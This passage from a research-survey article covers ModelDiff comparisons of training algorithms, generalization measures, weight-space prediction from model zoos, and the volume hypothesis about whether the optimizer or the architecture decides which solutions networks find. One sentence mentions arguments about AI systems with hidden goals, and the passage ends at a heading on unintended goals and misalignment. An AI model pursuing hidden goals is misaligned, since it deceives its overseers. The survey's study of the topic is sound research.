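2. For each test image, remove the part that the two algorithms share. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists, the remainder is θ₁ − (θ₁·θ₂)θ₂.
3. Find the main directions in which these remainders vary, using principal component analysis. Each direction u is a weighted combination of training images that matters to the first algorithm and much less to the second.
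4. Pick out the test images whose remainders point most strongly along u.
5. Look at those images, guess what they have in common, and design an edit that adds it to any image.
6. Apply the edit to all the test images and measure its average effect on 500 models from each algorithm.

Suppose the test photograph shows a spider on a web and there are only three training images: a spider on a leaf, a spider on a web and a frog. If the scaled datamodels are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the first algorithm and (1, 0, 0) for the second, the shared part is (0.8, 0, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.6, 0), which leaves only the training image with the web. Swapping the two algorithms and repeating the procedure shows what the second one uses and the first does not.

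Step 3 comes with a check that needs no human judgement. Let Θ₁ and Θ₂ be the tables of all the datamodels for each algorithm, with one row per test image. The quantity

‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖²

is large if giving more weight to some training images and less to others, as u prescribes, would change the first algorithm's outputs much more than the second's. This holds as far as the datamodels predict well.

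Datamodels also avoid a problem with comparing networks' internals. Two clock networks with different frequencies can look unrelated because their neurons don't correspond, but the 500th number in a datamodel always refers to the 500th training image. The method would even work for decision trees, which have no neurons. However, both algorithms have to use the same training set, so the results strictly concern two training recipes.

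### Three comparisons

Shah and colleagues tried the method on three common training choices. The first was whether to augment the training images by randomly flipping and cropping them, for networks that sort photographs into 17 kinds of animal. The second was whether to start from weights pretrained on ImageNet or from random ones, for networks that tell land birds from water birds. The third was how noisy to make gradient descent when training on CIFAR-10. A higher learning rate and smaller batches make it noisier.

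| Algorithms compared | Edit | Class | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With / without augmentation | Spider web over the image | Spider | +15% / +1% |
| With / without augmentation | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% / +2% |
| Pretrained / from scratch | Yellow square | Land bird | −4% / +12% |
| Pretrained / from scratch | Human face in the background | Land bird | +4% / −1% |
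| More / less noise | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +9% / +14% |
| More / less noise | Pattern resembling truck windows | Truck | +2% / +7% |

The effect sizes depend on how strong the edit is. In the detailed results, a web at 30% opacity has an effect of 11% rather than 15% in one population, and still 1% in the other. Stronger edits consistently widened the gap between the two populations.

Augmentation raised accuracy from about 82% to 89%, but it also made the networks rely more on webs to recognize spiders. The effect grew when the random crops could be smaller, perhaps because a small crop of a spider photograph may contain only web, so the network has to learn "spider" from the web alone. Pretraining removed one shortcut and introduced another, so no overall score for "reliance on shortcuts" would have described the change.

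The accuracies also differed in the other two comparisons (89% against 64%, and 93% against 89%), so ModelDiff might merely be finding images that the weaker algorithm gets wrong. To test this, Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only test images on which both algorithms usually gave the same answer. Five of the six directions hardly changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.977 to the originals), but the direction for human faces changed more (0.740).

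The result for faces might also hold only for the one pretrained network these models started from. A smaller pretrained network gave similar results, but two networks are a small sample of pretraining runs.

Finding these differences required training 120,000 models per algorithm for the animal comparison and 50,000 for each of the others. On the bird data, datamodels fitted to only 5,000 models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 to those fitted to 50,000, so a tenth as many models might have been enough. A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can make the edit without fitting datamodels first.

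### When a person names the pattern

The method's weak point is its fifth step, where a person looks at a set of pictures and decides what they have in common. People easily see patterns in pictures, including patterns unrelated to what a network uses.

Shah and colleagues make this step less arbitrary in two ways. They compare the selected images with random images of the same class, since any set of spider photographs will have spiders in common. They also use CLIP, a model that scores how well a word fits an image, to search about 20,000 common English words for those that fit the selected images better than the other images. The search returned "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur" for one set of birds, and "florists", "faces" and "counselors" for another, which a person still had to translate into an edit to the images.

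The main safeguard is the experiment in step 6. If the name is wrong, adding the named feature should not affect the two populations of models differently. This is a good test of whether the pattern is real, because it adds the feature to ordinary test images as well as the ones that suggested the pattern.

The experiment is less good at showing that the difference has been named exactly right. A yellow square also adds sharp corners and hides part of the picture. Models trained from scratch might respond more to any pasted square, and ruling that out would require squares of other colours. The experiment also can't reveal a difference that nobody recognized. The web and the polka dots came from the second and fifth strongest directions in the animal data, but a direction remains unexplained if researchers can't think of an edit to test it. ModelDiff can therefore establish that two algorithms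 differ in a certain way, but it doesn't produce a complete list of their differences.

### Ten thousand networks and forty measures

To find a general rule about which algorithms will do well, researchers need more than pairwise comparisons. They vary many settings at once and look for a measurable property that predicts the result in every combination. Huang and colleagues varied many settings in this way on a smaller scale, with recurrent networks.

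Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied seven settings of an image classifier: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, optimizer and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained all of them on CIFAR-10, repeated this five times, and trained them once more on photographs of house numbers, producing over 10,000 networks. They wanted to predict the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data.

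Training stopped when the loss reached a fixed low value. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the gap.

They tested 40 measures from theory and earlier experiments. A good measure should be higher for whichever of two networks has the larger gap. Kendall's τ counts how often this is true:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

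τ runs from −1 to 1, and a useless measure scores 0. But a measure can get a fairly high τ by tracking a single setting. One that captured depth perfectly and was random with respect to everything else would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second score, Ψ. They took small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, calculated τ within each group, and averaged the results for each setting and then over all seven settings. The same depth measure scores only 0.11 on Ψ.

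Even then, a setting might change both the measure and the gap without the measure having any influence on the gap. Their third score tests for this. For two networks, let V_μ be the sign of the difference in the measure and V_g the sign of the difference in the gap. The score is

K = min over S of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

Here S is any set of up to two settings whose values are known, H is the remaining uncertainty about which network has the larger gap, and I is the part of that uncertainty that the measure removes. K is zero if knowing two settings makes the measure redundant.

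| Measure | τ | Ψ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| Path norm (total strength of all routes from input to output) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| Variation of the gradient between batches, late in training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.033 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.013 |
| Spectral bound (based on how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 | 0.036 |
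| The true gap, with random noise of 2 points added | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.164 |

Sharpness did best. It measures the smallest change to the weights that raises training error to 10%. The number of weights scores zero on K because depth and width determine it completely. The spectral bound comes from a theorem in which a larger value allows a larger gap, but in these networks larger values went with smaller gaps. It still has the second-highest K in the table because K doesn't depend on whether a relationship runs in the expected direction.

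### What an average can hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against averaging a measure's errors across comparisons. If a measure ranks networks correctly in 95 comparisons and always wrongly in five, its average error is only 5%. But a theory of why networks generalize should hold in every case it covers, and the five failures would show where it breaks down.

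They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of five settings, using ten seeds for each. Each of their comparisons, which they call environments, pairs two combinations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3. The sign-error SE(e) is the fraction of pairs of runs in environment e for which the measure changes in the opposite direction to the gap. Where Jiang and colleagues in effect averaged this over environments, Dziugaite and colleagues took the worst case:

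robust error = max over e of SE(e)

They also discarded comparisons in which the two gaps were too close to distinguish using the test set. This left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width, because width hardly affected the gap in these networks. An average that includes the discarded comparisons is mostly noise.

All 24 measures tested had a robust error of 100%, meaning that for each measure, at least one change of setting moved it in the wrong direction on every seed.

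That standard is strict, and each added comparison makes it harder to meet. Dziugaite and colleagues use it mainly to find where a measure works. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some of those based on the size of the weights rose when the gap fell. On the house-number images alone, the path norm never failed to predict the effect of depth. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, even on average.

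They also object that a positive K does not establish a causal link, because fixing two settings leaves the others free to influence both the measure and the gap. Fixing all seven settings would remove this problem, but K would then be zero for every measure. Only the seeds would still vary, and Jordan's fully trained networks barely differed in true accuracy between seeds, so there would be almost nothing to predict.

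A measure can also correlate with the gap without causing it. One classical bound for linear classifiers depends on the size of the weights, but doubling all the weights of a trained classifier changes none of its predictions. The bound may still work well in practice, because the training method makes the size of the weights depend on how hard the data are to separate.

Zhang and Louis (2025) continued the debate in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. They trained the same network on pictures of clothing with slightly different settings. Switching the optimizer reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, and lowering the new optimizer's learning rate raised it above 100,000 again, but the test error hardly changed. They ask anyone who proposes a generalization measure to report such tests.

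One alternative that Zhang and Louis favour is a measure based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data. It correctly ranked data sets by difficulty where a leading measure of another kind could not distinguish them. But by construction, it does not depend on the optimizer, so it cannot help compare two algorithms that differ only in their optimizers. Some researchers would also argue that a measure should depend on the optimizer, because the optimizer can affect what a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree for cases where the learned function changes, and object only to measures that change substantially when the function stays the same.

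### Reading the settings from the weights

In the studies above, researchers chose the measures. Another approach is to treat the trained networks as data and use a second model to find whatever distinguishes them. This requires a model zoo, a large population of networks with a record of each one's settings, weights and performance.

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the Classifier*, trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings and saved each one's weights 20 times during training. They then trained "meta-classifiers" to predict one of these settings from a network's weights. When the networks all had the same architecture, the meta-classifiers could identify the training data set, the optimizer, the method of choosing starting weights and several other settings with fairly high accuracy, but they were less accurate for batch size.

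Much of this information can be recovered from a small part of the network. A meta-classifier given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, could still identify many settings. The initialization method was the easiest to recognize, even after training. The optimizer was easiest to identify from the biases (constants added to each neuron's input) of the early layers, and the data set from the first layer's filters, which respond to edges in the image.

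Two learning algorithms can produce recognizably different weights without producing different behaviour. Zhang and Louis prove that, for networks whose layers rescale their own activity, two different training schedules can give exactly the same function at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. A meta-classifier could easily tell such networks apart by their weights, but ModelDiff would correctly find no difference because the networks give the same output for every input.

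### Predicting accuracy without a test

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained a zoo of 120,000 very small classifiers, 30,000 on each of four data sets. They then tested how well a second model could predict a network's test accuracy from its 4,970 weights, without running the network on any images. On grayscale CIFAR-10, the best predictor explained 98.4% of the variance in test accuracy. It used only 56 numbers: the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases in each of four layers. Given all the individual weights instead, the same method explained 97.0%.

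The summary may have done better partly because it ignores the order of the neurons. A predictor that reads the raw list has to learn that the roughly 21 trillion orderings of a layer's 16 filters all give the same network.

The zoo has only one seed per combination of settings by design. In an earlier collection with three seeds per combination, the gap varied about a hundred times less between seeds than across the whole collection. If two runs share the same settings and one is in the training data while the other is in the test data, a predictor can identify the settings and repeat the answer from training.

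The high score is easy to misread. Many of the networks had learned nothing and scored about 10%, the level of guessing, so part of the task was to recognize failed training. Even the best networks reached only 56%. The networks were also too small to overfit, so their accuracy was about the same on new images as on the training images. Unterthiner and colleagues accept that their zoo is more likely to explain how networks train than why they generalize.

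The pattern may be more general, since predictors trained on one data set could rank networks trained on another by accuracy, and predictors trained on these tiny networks could rank much larger ones fairly well. But even a perfect prediction would not explain why a network is accurate. Adjusting an inaccurate network's weights until their percentiles matched those of an accurate one would probably not make it accurate.

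This research has since grown into a field called weight-space learning. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer predictors that treat networks as identical if they differ only in the order of their neurons, and models that generate weights for new networks. *WeightCLIP* (2026) links the representation of a network's weights to information about its training data. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts the final accuracy of networks that are still training, which could avoid the need to finish training the poor ones. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) cautions that such predictions can be unreliable for architectures and data outside those tested.

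The choice of zoo determines what a predictor can learn. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticizes an existing zoo of larger networks, trained with fixed settings and different seeds, because predicting a property from the weights then amounts to predicting seed noise. Its replacement zoos, which include networks with up to 86 million weights, deliberately vary the settings, so they suit studies of how settings affect weights. A researcher who wants to know why runs with the same settings differ needs the older kind of zoo, with many seeds at those settings.

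## Does the optimizer or the architecture decide which solution is found?

In the tomato example, 70 of the 100 runs learned to rely on colour. Suppose that instead of training, the researcher repeatedly fills the same network with random weights and keeps only the rare networks that label every training photograph correctly. If about 70% of these also rely on colour, the split comes from the architecture, and gradient descent is just a fast way to find a network that fits. If only 10% do, gradient descent itself makes reliance on colour more likely.

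The researcher is comparing two distributions over functions, where a function f is a complete list of a network's answers to some set of inputs. The training distribution is the model distribution with models grouped by their answers instead of their weights:

P_train(f | S) = Pr[a run on training set S ends with a network that computes f]

The random-weight distribution starts from P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes f before any training. Discarding every function that gets a training example wrong leaves

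P_random(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. P(f) measures how much of the space of possible weights computes f, so researchers call it the function's volume.

### A neuron with 27 settings

A single artificial neuron with two inputs is small enough to work all this out by hand. The inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings.

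Suppose the training set has two examples, (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the neuron should output 0 for both. Fifteen of the 27 settings fit, so P(S) is 15/27. These 15 settings compute four different functions, which differ only on the two inputs outside the training set.

The training distribution comes from running a classic learning rule from each of the 27 settings. The rule goes through the examples in order, and whenever the neuron wrongly outputs 1, it subtracts 1 from b and from the weight of every input that was 1. It stops when the neuron gets both examples right.

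| Outputs for (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Settings that fit | Random drawing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 12 | 80% | 81% |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 7% | 4% |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 7% | 7% |

The function that always outputs 0 dominates both columns because it has by far the largest volume. The learning rule also has a small effect, since it reaches the second function only half as often as the third or fourth. Counting the functions equally would have given each one 25%, so arguments that count solutions, such as some arguments about AI systems with hidden goals, have to weight them by volume.

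### A million trained networks

A real network can express far too many functions to list. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, therefore identified each function by its answers to a small test set. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which updates the network after each batch of examples.) In their main experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell even numbers from odd ones, then recorded the networks' answers to 100 new digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists of answers, so if all were equally likely, two runs would almost never produce the same list.

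Each experiment trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped training each one when it got every training example right, and counted how often each function appeared.

They built the random-weight distribution from a mathematical result about very wide networks, because practically no network with randomly drawn weights labels 10,000 digits correctly. If the layers are infinitely wide and the weights are random, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint bell-curve distribution known as a Gaussian process. Similar images tend to get similar outputs, and the architecture determines how similar. Standard formulas then give the distribution of outputs on the test images when the outputs on the training images are right, and a computer can easily draw from it.

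The two distributions were close in samples of a million draws each. The samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random ones. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution. Their probabilities in the two distributions usually agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for random ones. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar signals, with several architectures and optimizers. They conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalize at all.

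The agreement is less remarkable than those powers of ten make it seem. Mingard and colleagues also report that errors on different test images were nearly independent, as Jordan later found on CIFAR-10. The probability of a function is then the product of the probabilities of its answers to single images. Only a few of the 100 digits were hard, so any two methods that misclassify the same few digits at about the same rates will give similar probabilities to all the common functions.

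The match was also worse when the training data constrained the network less. With 1,000 training digits instead of 10,000, the functions in the random sample accounted for only about 40% of the trained networks. With a fifth of the training labels randomized, the functions common to both samples accounted for 99.3% of the random networks but only 24.3% of the trained ones, and the trained networks got 13.4% of the test digits wrong, compared with 5.8% for the random ones. Training still found nearly all the large-volume functions, but it also found many small-volume ones.

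Mingard and colleagues offer an informal explanation based on basins of attraction. A function's basin is the set of starting weights from which training leads to that function. If the volumes of functions differ by many powers of ten, the sizes of their basins will probably differ in much the same way, whatever the details of the optimizer. With noisy labels the volumes differ less, so those details matter more.

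### What the optimizer adds

The random-weight distribution does not depend on the optimizer, so if two optimizers lead to different functions on the same task, the difference must come from the optimizers. Mingard and colleagues compared four optimizers on the digits, using batches of 128 examples.

| Optimizer | Mean test error |
|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% |
| Adam | 2.20% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% |
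| RMSprop | 1.02% |

All four distributions correlated well with the random-weight one, but RMSprop made fewer than half as many errors as Adagrad. A difference that looks small on a scale of 30 powers of ten can therefore be large in practice. The researchers distinguish why networks generalize at all from how tuning makes them generalize better, and they argue that the architecture explains only the first.

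Comparing whole distributions of functions also showed which settings have equivalent effects. Adam with batches of 32 found much the same functions as RMSprop with batches of 128. Raising Adam's batch size from 128 to 512 increased its error from 2.20% to 2.67%, but quadrupling the learning rate brought the error back down to 2.14%, with nearly the same probabilities for the common functions as with batches of 128. But with a different loss, larger batches reduced the error.

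### Checking the approximation

No real network is infinitely wide, so the Gaussian process might misrepresent real random networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested this in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018). They drew ten million random networks of ordinary width and recorded how each one labelled ten images of digits. The common labellings appeared about as often as the Gaussian process predicted. But the test used only ten images, while a network in the main experiment has to fit 10,000.

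Mingard and colleagues ran a more direct test on a task small enough to need no approximation. The network had seven on/off inputs and learned from 32 of their 128 possible combinations. The researchers drew random weights ten billion times and kept every network that got all 32 right. Each function's probability among these networks again correlated with its probability under training, and the two were of similar size. Training favoured the most likely function about twice as strongly as random drawing did. The researchers had to choose target functions that random networks compute fairly often, because otherwise too few draws would have fitted, so the test provides little evidence about harder targets.

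Many of the other experiments needed a second approximation, because the formulas are exact only for a squared-error loss and most classifiers use a different one. This approximation made the probabilities too small, so Mingard and colleagues multiplied them by a constant, which was 3.59 for the digits and about 115,000 for the film reviews. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how the functions rank in probability than of how probable each one is.

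### Guess and Check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues avoided the Gaussian process by drawing random weights until a network fitted the training data, a method they called Guess and Check. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more space than those that do not. Their random networks seemed to generalize about as well as trained ones with the same loss, so they concluded that the optimizer's influence is secondary.

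Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced this result to the trained networks' starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from −1 to 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies every example correctly, its loss is already tiny and gradient descent nearly stops. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

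| Method | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| Training, starting weights from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| Training, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The range of the weights makes no difference to Guess and Check because, in these networks, multiplying a whole layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class scores higher.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted the data perfectly. Training improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as good as normally trained networks. The networks that generalize best must therefore take up only a small part of the space of networks that fit, at least with so little data.

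Peleg and Hein also criticize how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any answer, so Chiang and colleagues first divided each network's outputs by the size of its weights. They found that wider random networks generalized better at the same adjusted loss. Peleg and Hein argue that this adjustment isn't comparable across widths. When they instead divided the outputs by their maximum rate of change as the image changes, wider random networks generalized worse at the same adjusted loss. They based their own conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

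Average accuracy also let them separate the optimizer's influence from the architecture's. They attribute the effect of an architectural change to the architecture if it appears in both trained and random networks, and to the optimizer if it appears only in trained ones. Widening the networks improved the trained ones and left the random ones about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Adding layers made random networks worse and trained ones either worse or no better, which they attribute to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, because their training sets were tiny.

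Guess and Check cannot scale to much larger training sets. A random guess gets n yes-or-no labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in four billion for 32 examples, the most that Peleg and Hein used. Random networks can do better than random guesses, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have a similar problem when they want to know how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a certain energy, since those arrangements may be too rare to find by chance. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used physicists' methods to estimate the volume of weights at each combination of training loss and test performance, for networks with up to a million weights. At low training loss, the largest volume generally belonged to networks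 that did at least as well on new data as those trained by gradient descent. This supports the volume hypothesis, although the published version (2026) adds that the advantage was stronger in narrower networks and, in one example, disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two sides had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had at most 32 training examples, and Yang and colleagues had many more. Pakman and colleagues therefore measured volumes for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. To make this feasible, they used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The volume g(A, Q) is then the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

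They estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through the weight settings that avoids places it has already visited often.

1. Begin with the guess that g is 1 for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few random weights and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor above 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
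5. Once the walk has visited every combination about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and carry on. Stop when the factor is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one combination has a million settings and another has a thousand. Without step 3, the walk would spend a thousand times as long at the larger one. To spend equal time at both, it has to accept moves from the smaller to the larger a thousandth as often as moves the other way, which happens when g is a thousand times as high for the larger one. The values of g that make the visits equal are therefore proportional to the volumes. The longest of these calculations took 645 hours.

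Among settings that get every training image right, g falls off steeply on either side of its peak, so a random network that fits the data would almost certainly have a test accuracy near that peak. The table compares the peak with the results of training on all the data at every step and of training on small batches.

| Data and network | 30 images: random / full / batches | 300 images: random / full / batches | 600 images: random / full / batches |
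|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, basic | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9% | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3% | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7% |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2% | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0% | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0% |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0% | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6% | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3% |
| Clothing, basic | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3% | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4% | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7% |
| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9% | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6% | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4% |
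| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0% | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9% | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8% |

The average lead of full-data training over random weights falls from 26.8 points with 30 images to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the earlier results are consistent with each other. When data is scarce, the networks that fit it vary widely and gradient descent finds unusually good ones, but with more data, the typical network that fits is nearly as good as a trained one.

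The table supports this only in part. Every lead shrinks between 30 and 300 images, but four of the twelve grow again between 300 and 600. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because two accuracies that both approach 100% must get closer together. Error rates show a different pattern. With 30 images, the basic digit network makes 1.7 times as many errors with random weights as with full-data training, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. This ratio rises for all three digit networks and falls for all three clothing networks. Training is still ahead in every row at 600 images, whereas Yang and colleagues often found the largest volume at accuracies as good as those from training. We can reconcile the two results only by assuming that the trend continues well beyond 600 images and that networks limited to weights of +1 and −1 behave like ordinary ones.

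### Width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, looked for a setting simple enough that they could prove the answer. The task is to recover an unknown table of numbers from measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. In their experiments, they took 15 measurements of a table with 25 entries, so infinitely many tables fit the measurements. The true table had rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row.

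The "network" writes its answer as a product of d matrices:

W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁

The number of matrices d is the depth, and the size k of the inner matrices is the width. Let F be the event that random weights fit the measurements to within a fixed tolerance, and G the event that they are also close to the truth on everything the measurements leave open. Alexander and colleagues prove that as the width grows,

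P(G | F) − P(G) → 0

When the product is very wide, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one set of random weights and ignoring the data. Each entry is then a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave almost like independent draws from a bell curve, so the measurements give no information about the rest of the table. But an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent, started from small weights, finds the right table when d is 2 and the measurements are suitable. In this case, good generalization provably depends on the optimizer.

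Mingard and colleagues also assumed infinite width, but their random networks generalized well. The difference probably comes from the data. In the table task, the test combinations of entries have nothing in common with the measured ones. But a new picture of a 7 looks like the 7s in the training set, and the Gaussian process gives similar images similar outputs.

Depth has the opposite effect. The second theorem states that as the depth d grows, the probability that a fitting product is far from the true table shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, so a deep product is nearly rank one before any data are used, and few rank-one tables fit the measurements unless they are close to the true one. The theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, the measurements are suitable, the weights are scaled to keep the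 product at a fixed size, and there are no other operations between the matrices. A deep product would presumably be a poor choice for a high-rank table.

The experiments on real networks do not agree with these theorems, or with each other.

| Study | Effect of width on random networks | Effect of depth on random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein (images) | About none | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues (images) | Mostly better | Mixed |
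| Alexander and colleagues (tables) | Worse | Better |

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), a forerunner of the work by Yang and colleagues, also found that depth helped. The tasks, amounts of data and kinds of weights all differ between studies, so there may be no general rule.

### Optimizers that do worse than random weights

Training can also be worse than random sampling at finding solutions that generalize. One case may be grokking, the delay between memorizing and generalizing on modular addition. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the delay to glass, which forms when a molten material cools too fast for its atoms to settle into a crystal. On this account, gradient descent gets trapped in solutions that memorize, although solutions that generalize take up a larger volume of parameter space. An experimental optimizer based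 on the Wang-Landau method eliminated the delay.

Networks found by training and by random sampling may differ even when they are equally accurate. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers trained with a standard optimizer to transformers sampled from the largest volume, all with the same near-perfect performance on modular arithmetic. The trained transformers were more fragile under added noise. The sampled ones had weights of higher effective rank, which roughly means that their layers used more independent directions. Comparing the networks' functions cannot detect this difference, because it involves only their answers.

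### Why would good solutions take up more space?

One could object that even if the volume hypothesis is true of some network and task, it only restates what needs explaining. The question is why networks that fit the data tend to generalize, and the answer is that most of the weights that fit the data generalize. Valle Pérez and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 to an earlier theory about the volume of basins, which didn't explain why the volumes differ so much. Pakman and colleagues add that whether the volume of "good" solutions is large depends on which answers to new inputs are right, as well as on the network and the training data.

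The neuron with 27 settings shows this. Random settings that fit the training data get 87% of the unseen inputs right on average if the right output is always 0, but 50%, which is no better than guessing, if the right output is 1 for (1, 1), even though the volumes are the same in both cases.

Both teams give the same reply, which is that random networks have a bias towards simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues start from a general bound on the probability of a function:

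P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, every extra bit of description halves the highest probability f can have. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a network has any bias.

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights up to ten billion times for a network with seven on/off inputs. The network can compute nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions, but a few appeared repeatedly. They estimated by extrapolation that the functions' probabilities span about 39 powers of ten. The functions with high probability all had short descriptions. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

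Simplicity can be measured without a test set, so this explanation is not circular. It is also testable. It predicts that networks should generalize badly when the right answers follow no simple rule, and these networks did. It also predicts that a network without the bias toward simplicity should generalize worse. In certain deep networks, the bias fades when the random weights are large, and Pakman and colleagues cite later work in which a change of this kind also harmed generalization.

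The bias can even be turned into a guarantee about error. Let m be the number of training examples in a task with two classes, and ε the average error on new data of random networks that fit them all. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, if a random network fits the examples with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, its average error is at most 13%. Coin flips would get all 10,000 labels right with a much smaller probability, 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, for which the formula gives a limit of 50%, no better than guessing. Zhang and Louis's preferred measure of generalization also relies on P(S), the probability that a random network fits the examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this probability with a Gaussian process and compared the resulting limits with the errors of trained networks of one type.

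| Data | Upper limit on error | Error of trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 13.4% | 2.3% |
| Clothing | 17.5% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, in two classes | 48.5% | 32.0% |

The limits are loose, but they rank the data sets correctly. Strictly, they apply only to random networks, so using them for trained networks assumes that the two kinds of network have similar distributions.

The simplicity reply also relies on the assumption that the tasks people care about have simple answers. That seems plausible for recognizing digits, but what counts as simple depends on the measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures, which correlated but did not always agree, and they leave open which one best captures the regularities of real data. Without such a measure, the theory cannot predict whether colour or shape would take up more of the tomato network's volume.

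### The volume around one network

All these estimates measure the total volume of the settings that fit the data, wherever they lie. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates the volume around a single trained network. This is useful for someone who has only one model, but Pakman and colleagues point out that it is a different quantity. It is the volume of a region where the training loss stays low, and estimating it doesn't require knowing how the network does on new data. The volume hypothesis concerns how much of the volume of settings that fit the training data belongs to settings that also do well on new data.

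The two can also differ enormously for a single function. P(f) includes every copy of a network that differs only in the order of its neurons, and any unrelated parameter settings that compute the same function, while a local estimate covers only the region around one network. A function could therefore have a small volume around each network that computes it but still be likely to be drawn at random, if enough separate regions compute it.

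## What have populations shown about unintended goals and misalignment?

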